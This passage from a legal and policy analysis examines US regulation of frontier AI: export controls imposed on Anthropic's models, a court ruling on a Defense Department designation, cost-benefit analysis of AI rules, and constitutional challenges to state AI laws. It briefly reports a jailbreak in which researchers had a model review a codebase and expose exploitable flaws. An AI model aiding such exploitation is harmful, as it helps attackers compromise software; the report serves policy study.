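- **June 12:** Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and disabled both models for all customers.
- **June 26:** Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- **June 30:** He lifted the controls on both models.
- **July 1:** Anthropic restored access to Fable 5.

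#### The stated basis

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as fairly common for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but finds no precedent for one covering every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

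Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence for items that pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

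Reuters reported that Lutnick acted because officials feared Anthropic's models might be diverted to foreign military intelligence (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (*Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Business Standard). The two reports are compatible because he named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but gave no facts to show that it existed.

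The order was also much broader than its stated basis justified. Fear of Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not by itself explain a ban on users in Canada or on Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce could argue that intelligence services work through people and companies in friendly countries, and that Anthropic could not check nationality quickly. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support to the fear of diversion. But under *State Farm*, Commerce would have had to make that argument itself and explain why a narrower restriction would not work.

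#### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic objected on the facts the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It believed the government was reacting to one narrow jailbreak, asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models for this reason would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

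In the report behind the order, Amazon researchers had used Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested these findings and found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

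Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, but anyone with the report could check it, since the other models were on the market. If the result is correct, it is a serious objection to the restriction, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. Officials could still reasonably worry on June 12, because Fable had been public for only three days and had the same underlying model as Mythos, so they could not yet know how much more a better jailbreak might unlock. That would have been a reasonable argument for a short pause while experts tested the model, but Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice".

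Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing evidence on June 18. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they requested the technical evaluations, the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding, and the criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. A judge would ask much the same under *State Farm* and, unlike the four members, could set the action aside if the answers were poor.

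#### Is an answer an export?

The legal theory behind the order was also new. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sends a question and gets an answer, but does not receive the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that remote access to software of this kind was not an export.

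The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a good counterexample. People can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The order was easier to defend for foreign employees who could see the weights themselves, since that access probably is a release.

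After *Loper Bright*, judges would interpret the statute without deferring to Commerce. They still sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) they should not if a new reading unfairly surprises companies. Commerce would therefore have had a weak case in an ordinary lawsuit. But because of the exemption in export-control law, a challenger would have to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers or broken another law.

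On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that used Fable, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that Congress had protected the flow of informational materials across borders. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which gave the government a strong argument that there was nothing left to decide. No ruling on the merits appears to be public.

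#### The settlement

In his June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for the selected users of Mythos, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls in return for Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so and offered no right of appeal.

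Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. According to the company, federal testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the testers thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see what finding had justified the suspension.

Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order on frontier AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. In September, Lutnick said that Anthropic had "done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Other developers can't learn from that remark how to avoid the same treatment.

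Commerce has since used export-control law to issue a broader rule on remote access, though it covers chips and not models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on November 19, so companies must follow it during the public comment period, which lasts 60 days from publication. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also formally removed a Biden-era export control on model weights that the administration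 had declined to enforce.

### A thin record that a court did review

Anthropic had more success against another national-security measure, because the measure was subject to the APA. The company had refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

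The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. On August 27, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the designation was arbitrary and capricious. The court also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the statute and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights.

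Congress had defined a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. The department first claimed that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them, then backed away from this claim in court. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. The court saw no connection between open criticism and secret sabotage. It also pointed out that, days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which makes little sense if he believed the company would sabotage them.

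The department argued, as in *Baltimore Gas*, that it was owed the strongest deference because it was making predictions within its special expertise. The court replied that even maximum deference would not help without an articulable reason to expect sabotage. Hegseth had also stated, as the statute required, that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

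This is one trial court's decision, and the facts were unusually bad for the government. The court found that officials wanted to punish a critic, so the ruling is a poor guide to how judges would treat an agency that sincerely feared a dangerous model but had little evidence. Judges would probably be more patient with that agency's predictions, but it would still have to identify the danger, connect it to the words of the statute, and explain why a milder measure would not work. Lutnick's June 12 letter contained little of this, but under export-control law Commerce did not have to defend the letter in the same way.

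## Weighing costs against benefits that cannot be counted

Before a federal rule reaches a court, the agency usually has to persuade White House officials that the rule's benefits justify its costs. An agency writing a rule against AI catastrophes can estimate what companies will spend to comply, but it has no reliable dollar figure for the harm the rule would prevent.

### Who must compare costs and benefits

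Since 1993, President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 has required federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules, according to Robinson in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The full requirement applies to rules with an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, but President Trump revoked that change, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*.

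The agency sends its draft rule and analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA reviews them before the agency proposes the rule and again before it issues the rule, and can send a weak analysis back. Rules on military or foreign affairs functions are exempt, but export controls on civilian goods are not.

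A company can't sue an agency for breaking the executive order, so the wording of the statute matters more in court. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency with power to regulate where "appropriate" had to consider cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), it held that the Clean Air Act barred the EPA from considering cost when it set air-quality standards. Congress could write an AI statute that requires an agency to consider cost or one that forbids it.

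### What the current guidance allows

OMB's instructions for the analysis are in Circular A-4, and the version in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, but on January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to reinstate the 2003 version (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025). OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

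Under the 2003 circular, an agency that can't put a dollar value on an important benefit should describe the benefit, explain why it can't be given one, and use professional judgement to decide how much weight it deserves. The agency should also do a break-even analysis, which means calculating how small the benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. For rules with annual effects above $1 billion, it should also present a formal analysis of the uncertainty.

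Critics have long worried that officials will ignore benefits that have no dollar value. OIRA's proposed guidelines directed agencies not to use such benefits as "trump cards". The Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* took this to mean that "agencies better monetize if they want it counted".

The return to the 2003 version also affects whose deaths count, because under it an agency should focus on people living in the United States and report effects abroad separately. If the 10,000 expected deaths a year in GovAI's hypothetical bioterrorism example were spread evenly across the world's population, about 420 would be in the United States, and the main estimate would fall from $120 billion to about $5 billion.

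Agencies now face lighter requirements when they repeal a rule. In The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), former OIRA analyst Stuart Shapiro describes an October 2025 memo that cut OIRA's review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28 and let agencies leave some benefits of deregulation unquantified, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, add that the administration has told agencies to repeal rules that no statute requires, whatever their costs and benefits. An agency could therefore repeal an AI safety rule with much less analysis than it needed to issue one.

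President Trump's January 2025 order also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. It exempts rules related to national and homeland security, which gives officials a reason to present an AI rule as a security measure. The quality of the analysis may matter less than who is president. Shapiro writes that when the analysis conflicted with the president's preferences, decisions almost always followed the preferences.

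### A break-even analysis

Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents break-even analysis as a way for analysts to help with decisions that ultimately belong to the president and his appointees. Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and is meant to prevent an event that would do $100 billion of damage. The agency divides the cost by the damage:

*$200 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points*

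A rule that costs $200 million a year to prevent an event that would cause $100 billion in damage pays for itself if it lowers the event's annual probability by at least 0.2 percentage points. If the probability without the rule is 1%, the rule has to reduce it to 0.8%. If the probability is only 0.1%, even a perfect rule would prevent just $100 million of expected damage a year, half its cost. The rule would then pay for itself only if it also prevented at least $100 million a year of other harm, such as ordinary cybercrime.

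The table gives the share of the risk that the same $200 million rule would have to remove:

| Annual probability without the rule | $10 billion harm | $100 billion harm | $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | 20% |
| 1% | Cannot pay | 20% | 2% |
| 5% | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |

An error in the cost estimate matters much less than an error in the probability. If the true cost were half or double the estimate, the required risk reduction in the middle cell would be 10% or 40%. But experts can disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand or more. For a $100 billion harm, the rule's benefits can't match its cost if the probability is 0.01%, while at 20% the rule has to remove only 1% of the risk. The agency would learn little from a better cost estimate until it had narrowed the range of probabilities.

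Break-even analysis lets the agency avoid stating a probability, but anyone who wants to know whether the rule is worthwhile still needs one. The agency also has to use a probability that matches the harm. Combining the damage from a trillion-dollar attack with the probability of any serious attack would be misleading, because most serious attacks would be far smaller.

### What happened when agencies used it for terrorism

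After the attacks of September 2001, the Department of Homeland Security had to justify expensive rules against rare events, and often did so with break-even analysis. Its Transportation Security Administration used this method for its 2016 rule on full-body scanners at airports.

Willis and LaTourrette, two RAND researchers, applied the method in 2008 to a rule requiring passports or similar documents at the land borders with Canada and Mexico. They used a commercial model to estimate expected terrorism losses at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would have to prevent 7% to 13% of those losses to cover its cost. If the true losses were half as large, the required share would double. The calculation could not show whether checking documents would prevent the required share.

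In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart, prominent critics of American spending on security, applied the same arithmetic to the overall increase in homeland-security spending since 2001. They calculated that, to justify its cost, the increase would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the attempted Times Square car bombing of 2010. That number depends on their choice of attack. A supporter of the spending could choose attacks on the scale of September 11 and get a far smaller number.

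Agencies can also count the same prevented attack several times. If each of six rules has to remove a fifth of the original risk to justify its cost, they can't all succeed, because together they would have to remove 120% of it. An agency that considered each rule separately might still approve all six. The same could happen with AI if separate agencies used the same hypothetical pandemic to justify rules on developers, chip exports and DNA suppliers.

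### How weak analysis sank a disclosure rule

An agency that leaves a benefit unquantified may have to defend that choice in court. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered companies to disclose, each quarter, daily data on their purchases of their own shares and to explain why they made them. The SEC believed investors needed to know whether a company bought its shares because they were cheap or because executives wanted to increase their own pay. It wrote that many of the rule's effects could not be quantified, and asked the public for data that might help.

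The US Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups suggested three ways to measure the effects. One was to repeat a British study of how many companies had used share purchases to trigger a bonus that executives would otherwise have missed. The SEC later admitted that it had never considered the suggestions.

In *Chamber of Com of the USA v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit agreed that the SEC had no general duty to quantify a rule's effects. But the SEC had justified its lack of numbers by claiming that none were possible, so it had to answer people who explained how to get them. The SEC relied on *Prometheus*, in which the Supreme Court had excused an agency from doing new studies. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency need not create data, but can't request existing data and then ignore it.

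The judges also found that the SEC had not substantiated the rule's benefits. The agency had never shown that improperly motivated share purchases were a real problem, and argued that the mere possibility of such purchases left investors uncertain. The judges answered that concern about uncertainty should grow with the probability and size of the harm. They also found that the SEC contradicted itself by claiming that the disclosures would give investors valuable information but would reveal too little to cost companies much. The court gave the SEC 30 days to fix the rule, then struck it down on December 19 (Fifth Circuit, 2023).

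*Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) argues that the SEC could easily have answered most of these objections from its internal files. The SEC had published a 102-page proposal and a 209-page final rule, and considered 183 comments. The paper argues that agencies don't put so much work into imaginary problems, and that courts should accept internal memos and emails as evidence of what officials considered. This would help an agency that had considered an objection but left it out of its published explanation. It would not have helped the SEC on the three suggestions it admitted ignoring. The amount of work officials put into a rule is also weak evidence that the problem is real.

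A longer explanation is unlikely to protect an AI rule in court. Phillips and Moffa cite research that found no significant link between the length of an agency's explanation and the agency's success in court. They also cite an average reversal rate of 46% across earlier studies of court challenges to agency decisions.

A rule requiring AI developers to report their test results would resemble the SEC's rule, since both are meant to correct a lack of information about a possible harm. A court following this decision would want evidence that the harm is a genuine problem. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would be much more persuasive than a general statement of concern. The judges wrote that an agency should respond very differently to matters of "low probability or low magnitude" than to those where both are high. They did not explain how to treat a harm that is very unlikely but enormous.

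An AI agency would also have trouble claiming that catastrophic risk can't be quantified, because SaferAI and GovAI have published methods for quantifying it. If a commenter submitted those methods, the agency would have to use them or explain why they were too unreliable. To explain that, it could begin by citing SaferAI's own advice not to base decisions on its exact numbers.

In August 2025 the same court went further and sent other SEC rules back because the agency had not considered and quantified their combined economic effect, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NAPFM v. SEC*. An agency that issued separate AI rules on reporting, security and audits might therefore have to add up their costs. But these decisions bind only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and the SEC's statutes specifically require it to consider efficiency and competition, which an AI statute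 might not do.

### Evidence that a rule would work

Even an agency that knew the exact probability of a catastrophe would need to know how much of that risk its rule would remove. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington group that generally opposes regulation, complains in *Rules for Robots* that AI proposals lack evidence of "both tangible problems and efficacy of solutions". The 2026 incidents have added evidence of tangible problems, but evidence that the proposed solutions would work is still largely lacking.

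*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study that RAND ran in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy judged the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They considered both uncertain for most categories, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on.

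The experts rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising categories. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

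These ratings can't supply the missing number in a break-even analysis. An expert may rate mandatory audits poorly because they would not reduce risk, would cost too much, or would never pass Congress. Only the first reason directly concerns the benefit. The experts also answered before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws. Illinois has since required outside audits, so they were politically feasible in at least one state. The study is better evidence that specialists had little confidence in the available measures than that any of those measures fails.

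To estimate what a rule achieves, the agency also has to subtract what companies would do without it. Suppose a safeguard removes 60% of the risk from any developer that uses it, and the rule covers developers responsible for 80% of the total risk. If companies behind three-quarters of that covered risk would adopt the safeguard anyway, the rule itself removes:

*0.60 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.12, or 12% of the risk*

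If a $100 billion harm has a 1% chance of happening each year, a rule that cuts that chance by 12% beyond what voluntary adoption would achieve is worth $120 million a year. Suppose the required safeguard costs the covered companies $200 million a year in total, but three-quarters of that is spent by companies that would have paid for it anyway. The rule then adds only $50 million in costs, well below its benefit. An analyst who adjusts the benefit for voluntary adoption but still counts the full $200 million as the cost would wrongly reject the rule.

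### What compliance costs

Good data on what the new state laws cost developers do not appear to be public. The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 reporting proposal would take 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $750,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. If the annual chance of a $100 billion harm were 1%, the rule would pay for itself by removing less than a thousandth of that risk. Even if the true cost were 100 times higher, the rule would have to remove only 7.5%.

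Delay may be the largest cost of a strict rule, and counting hours of paperwork leaves it out. If a month's delay to one new model each year cost users $1 billion in lost value, the rule would have to cut the annual probability of the $100 billion harm by one percentage point to break even, which would mean eliminating a 1% risk entirely. The delay might also postpone useful work in medicine or cybersecurity, and the agency would have to count that loss too. Reporting rules can therefore be justified even if their cost estimates are far off, while rules that delay releases are justified only if the baseline risk is high or the measure is very effective.

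### Whether the worst case should decide

Very large harms can overwhelm the rest of the calculation. Suppose a disaster would kill a billion people and an agency values each death at $12 million, close to the figure that federal agencies use, for a total harm of $12 quadrillion. If the annual chance of the disaster is one in a million, the expected harm is $12 billion a year, and a $200 million rule would justify its cost by removing less than 2% of the risk. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected harm is only $12 million a year, and the rule would cost more than the harm it could prevent. No existing evaluation, trial or expert panel can establish which of those two probabilities is closer to the truth.

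Supporters of counting such harms answer that leaving them out treats their probability as zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. Because a society can't recover from the worst disasters, it may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid them, as people do when they buy insurance. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman applied a mathematical version of this argument to climate change. He showed that if probability falls slowly enough as losses get larger, the expected loss can grow without limit, and the extreme cases then dominate the analysis.

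Opponents object that almost any rule would pass such a test if someone could describe a bad enough disaster. Rules can also cause unlikely catastrophes. Slowing American developers might let a hostile state build a dangerous system first, or delay a tool that would have stopped a natural pandemic. Counting remote disasters on only one side biases the analysis. The dollar value is also questionable at this scale, since $12 quadrillion is about a century of the world's economic output. Agencies derive the value of a death from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and those amounts are a poor guide to what humanity would pay to avoid a collapse.

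The objection about bias is the strongest, but it is a reason to examine remote disasters on both sides, not to ignore them all. An agency could compare a rule's costs and benefits with and without the worst case. If the benefits exceed the costs just by reducing harms for which there is decent evidence, such as large cyberattacks, the agency doesn't need the worst case to justify the rule. If they exceed the costs only because of a disaster whose probability nobody can estimate within a factor of a thousand, officials are making a value judgement about how much to spend on safety, and they should openly defend it as one.

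## Constitutional challenges to state laws

White House orders to weigh costs and benefits bind federal agencies, not state legislatures. To get a federal court to strike down a state AI law, a company usually has to show that the law violates the US Constitution or conflicts with federal law. How much evidence the state needs to defend the law depends on the company's claim. The state may need none if the law is an ordinary economic regulation. If the law restricts or compels speech, the state may have to prove that the harm is real and that the law would reduce it.

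### From a conceivable reason to proof of cause

Courts review most business regulation for a rational basis. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required some satellite television systems to get a local franchise and exempted others. The justices wrote that a legislature may act on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The challenger must disprove every conceivable reason for the law. Under this standard, California does not need even the statement in SB 53's findings that "there is concern" about catastrophic risk.

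Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech because of its content. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors and defended the ban with psychological studies. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck it down because the studies showed at most a correlation between the games and small effects, such as children making louder noises just after playing. The majority required California to show a direct causal link and wrote that the state bore the risk of uncertainty. Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have deferred to the legislators' reading of conflicting studies.

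California had tried to rely on the *Turner Broadcasting* cases, which concerned a federal law that made cable companies carry local stations. The law did not depend on what the stations broadcast, so the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. In 1994 the justices said the government must show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural", and sent the case back for more evidence. In 1997 five justices upheld the law because Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. They also considered evidence gathered after Congress acted. A state could likewise defend a 2025 law with incidents from 2026, whereas a federal agency has to defend a rule with the reasons it gave when it issued the rule.

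Courts can apply a more lenient test, set out in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), to required disclosures about a product. Under this test, a state may require a business to give purely factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court found the harm purely hypothetical, because California had not shown that women were unaware the centres were unlicensed, and it found the required notices too burdensome.

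| Standard | Typical law | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary economic regulation | Nothing, unless the challenger rules out every conceivable reason |
| *Zauderer* | Required facts about a product or service | A harm that is more than hypothetical, and a modest burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech, or limits on speech that ignore its content | A real harm that the law directly reduces |
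| Strict scrutiny | Limits based on content, or compelled opinions | A compelling need and no less restrictive way to meet it |

Even intermediate scrutiny doesn't always require new studies. A blog post on a recycling-label case, *dct strikes down California's new recyclability law on vagueness/1A grounds*, quotes precedents that let states rely on studies from other places, on history, or on "simple common sense". Common sense is less reliable for predicting what an unreleased AI model will do than for predicting whether a label will confuse shoppers.

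### Publishing a safety framework

The most relevant decisions come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned AB 587, which required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the requirement probably compelled companies to express opinions on contested subjects and probably failed strict scrutiny. California could have asked companies whether they moderated such content without making them define the categories.

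In November 2026 the court made a similar distinction for climate disclosures in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. They treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. But they found that California probably could not require companies to estimate their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or to publish reports on their climate-related financial risk. The risk reports required predictions about uncertain events and value judgements on a politically contested subject, so they failed strict scrutiny.

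The judges also looked for evidence behind each of the state's purposes. They rejected California's claim that it was preventing misleading speech, because the record did not show that companies routinely misled people when they discussed climate change. California had submitted no evidence that reporting suppliers' emissions would reduce them.

SB 53 requires a developer to disclose facts about its own conduct, such as whether it used outside evaluators, what they found and how it protects its model weights. The law also requires an assessment of catastrophic risk, which is a prediction. A developer could therefore cite *Sanchez* and argue that California has made it give opinions on a contested subject, following the state's list of topics. It could also argue that California had a less restrictive option, because leading companies published safety policies voluntarily before SB 53.

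California's best answer is that the framework describes how a company manages the dangers of its own product, using thresholds the company chooses. The company doesn't have to agree that a catastrophe is likely. By contrast, the cancer warning that California required for the weedkiller glyphosate made sellers repeat one side of a scientific dispute, and the Ninth Circuit blocked it in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). If SB 53 required developers to warn that their models could cause mass deaths, disagreement among experts about that risk would make the warning much harder to defend.

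Voluntary publication is also a weaker alternative for AI than it may appear, because a company can withdraw a voluntary policy or leave out an embarrassing result. If California proved the allegation that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents, that would support this point. On balance, the factual parts of SB 53 look fairly safe from constitutional challenge, and the published summaries of risk assessments are the most vulnerable. California should defend the summaries mainly as a way to inform people, because it has little evidence that publishing them prevents attacks.

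Courts could still block even the factual parts. *Sanchez* was a 2–1 decision on preliminary relief, and National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) notes that Judge Bennett would have blocked the whole emissions law. In his view, facts about a company don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. AI developers could make the same argument about customers, since the people most at risk from a misused model may never buy it.

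### Reporting incidents confidentially

A company can bring a First Amendment claim even if only officials will read its report. California used to require charities to give the attorney general confidential lists of their major donors. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened donors' freedom of association far more than necessary. At trial, the state had little evidence that it had used the lists to start investigations, and it had accidentally put almost 2,000 of the confidential documents online.

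In 2024, the Ninth Circuit also blocked a confidential reporting duty in a California law on children's online safety. The law required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. Legal Newsline reports that the court set aside most of a preliminary injunction against the law but kept the part that blocked this duty. The judges objected that California had in effect made companies act as its censors.

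SB 53's requirement to report incidents is easier to defend. Companies report what a model did and when, which leaves little room for opinion, and they do not have to suppress anyone's speech. The closest comparison may be the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld a requirement that drugmakers report price information to Oregon. The court treated this economic information as commercial speech. But the drugmakers were reporting on products they sell, and an AI incident may involve a research model that no customer can use.

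California could cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence of an information gap. Its defense would be stronger if it also showed that officials use the reports, for example to warn other developers about a common failure. If Cal OES collected reports for years without using them, a challenger could compare them to the unused donor lists.

### Withholding a model from release

SB 53 does not directly ban the release of a dangerous model. If a state passed such a ban, the evidence it would need to defend it in court could range from none to proof of causation, depending on how judges classified the ban.

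Developers would argue that a model's answers are speech, that training and instructions reflect editorial choices, and that users have a right to receive information. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, relied partly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) in its suit against Colorado. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said that a social media company's choices about what to include in a feed can be expressive.

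States would answer that nobody at the company chooses or even sees most of a model's answers. A model that breaks into a network is also engaging in conduct, whatever it writes along the way. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit left most of a California law on addictive social media feeds in force. The judges thought that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on the facts about how it works.

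Model weights raise a different problem, because they are numbers that a computer runs. Appeals courts held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that computer code can be protected speech. But the *Corley* court upheld a ban on posting code that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, applying intermediate scrutiny because the ban targeted what the code did. The case for full protection is weaker for weights than for source code, because researchers can read source code as an explanation of a method but can learn very little directly from reading billions of weights.

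If judges treated a release ban as a product-safety rule, they would apply *Beach* and almost certainly uphold it. If they treated it as a limit on what a model does that also affects speech, they would look for evidence like that in *Turner*. As with a federal ban, the state's evidence would be stronger for cyber risk than for biological risk.

A ban on models because they explain virology would look much more like a limit on content. Under *Brown*, the state would need to show a causal link, which Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did not establish. The state could reply that detailed help with a planned crime has never had full protection. That is a good reason to punish someone who knowingly gives such help, but a release ban would also block millions of lawful conversations.

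Courts have sometimes asked for less proof of very severe harms, but mainly when the federal government was defending national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods. The majority accepted that officials in this field must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". A state can't easily claim that deference, since it does not run foreign policy or intelligence agencies. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, partly because a mistake could be irreversible. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A state that banned one AI model could face the same problem if others with the same abilities were available.

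### The suits so far

No suit against SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 appears to be public as of December 2026. The case most likely to affect these laws concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish high-level summaries of their training data.

xAI sued in late December 2025. Its complaint, quoted in National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026), calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and claims that consumers care about how a product performs, not about technical details of its data. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he was inclined to think the law would pass *Zauderer*. He applied intermediate scrutiny anyway, because the Supreme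 Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries have little value or that the law requires too much. The relevant evidence here is about whether disclosure is useful, and California doesn't have to prove that training data cause harm.

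xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the company wants strict scrutiny, while California wants something close to rational-basis review. A broad win for xAI could endanger SB 53 and encourage challenges in New York and Illinois, although Ninth Circuit rulings don't bind courts there. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI at the hearing on November 18 and cited the drug-price and climate decisions, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted.

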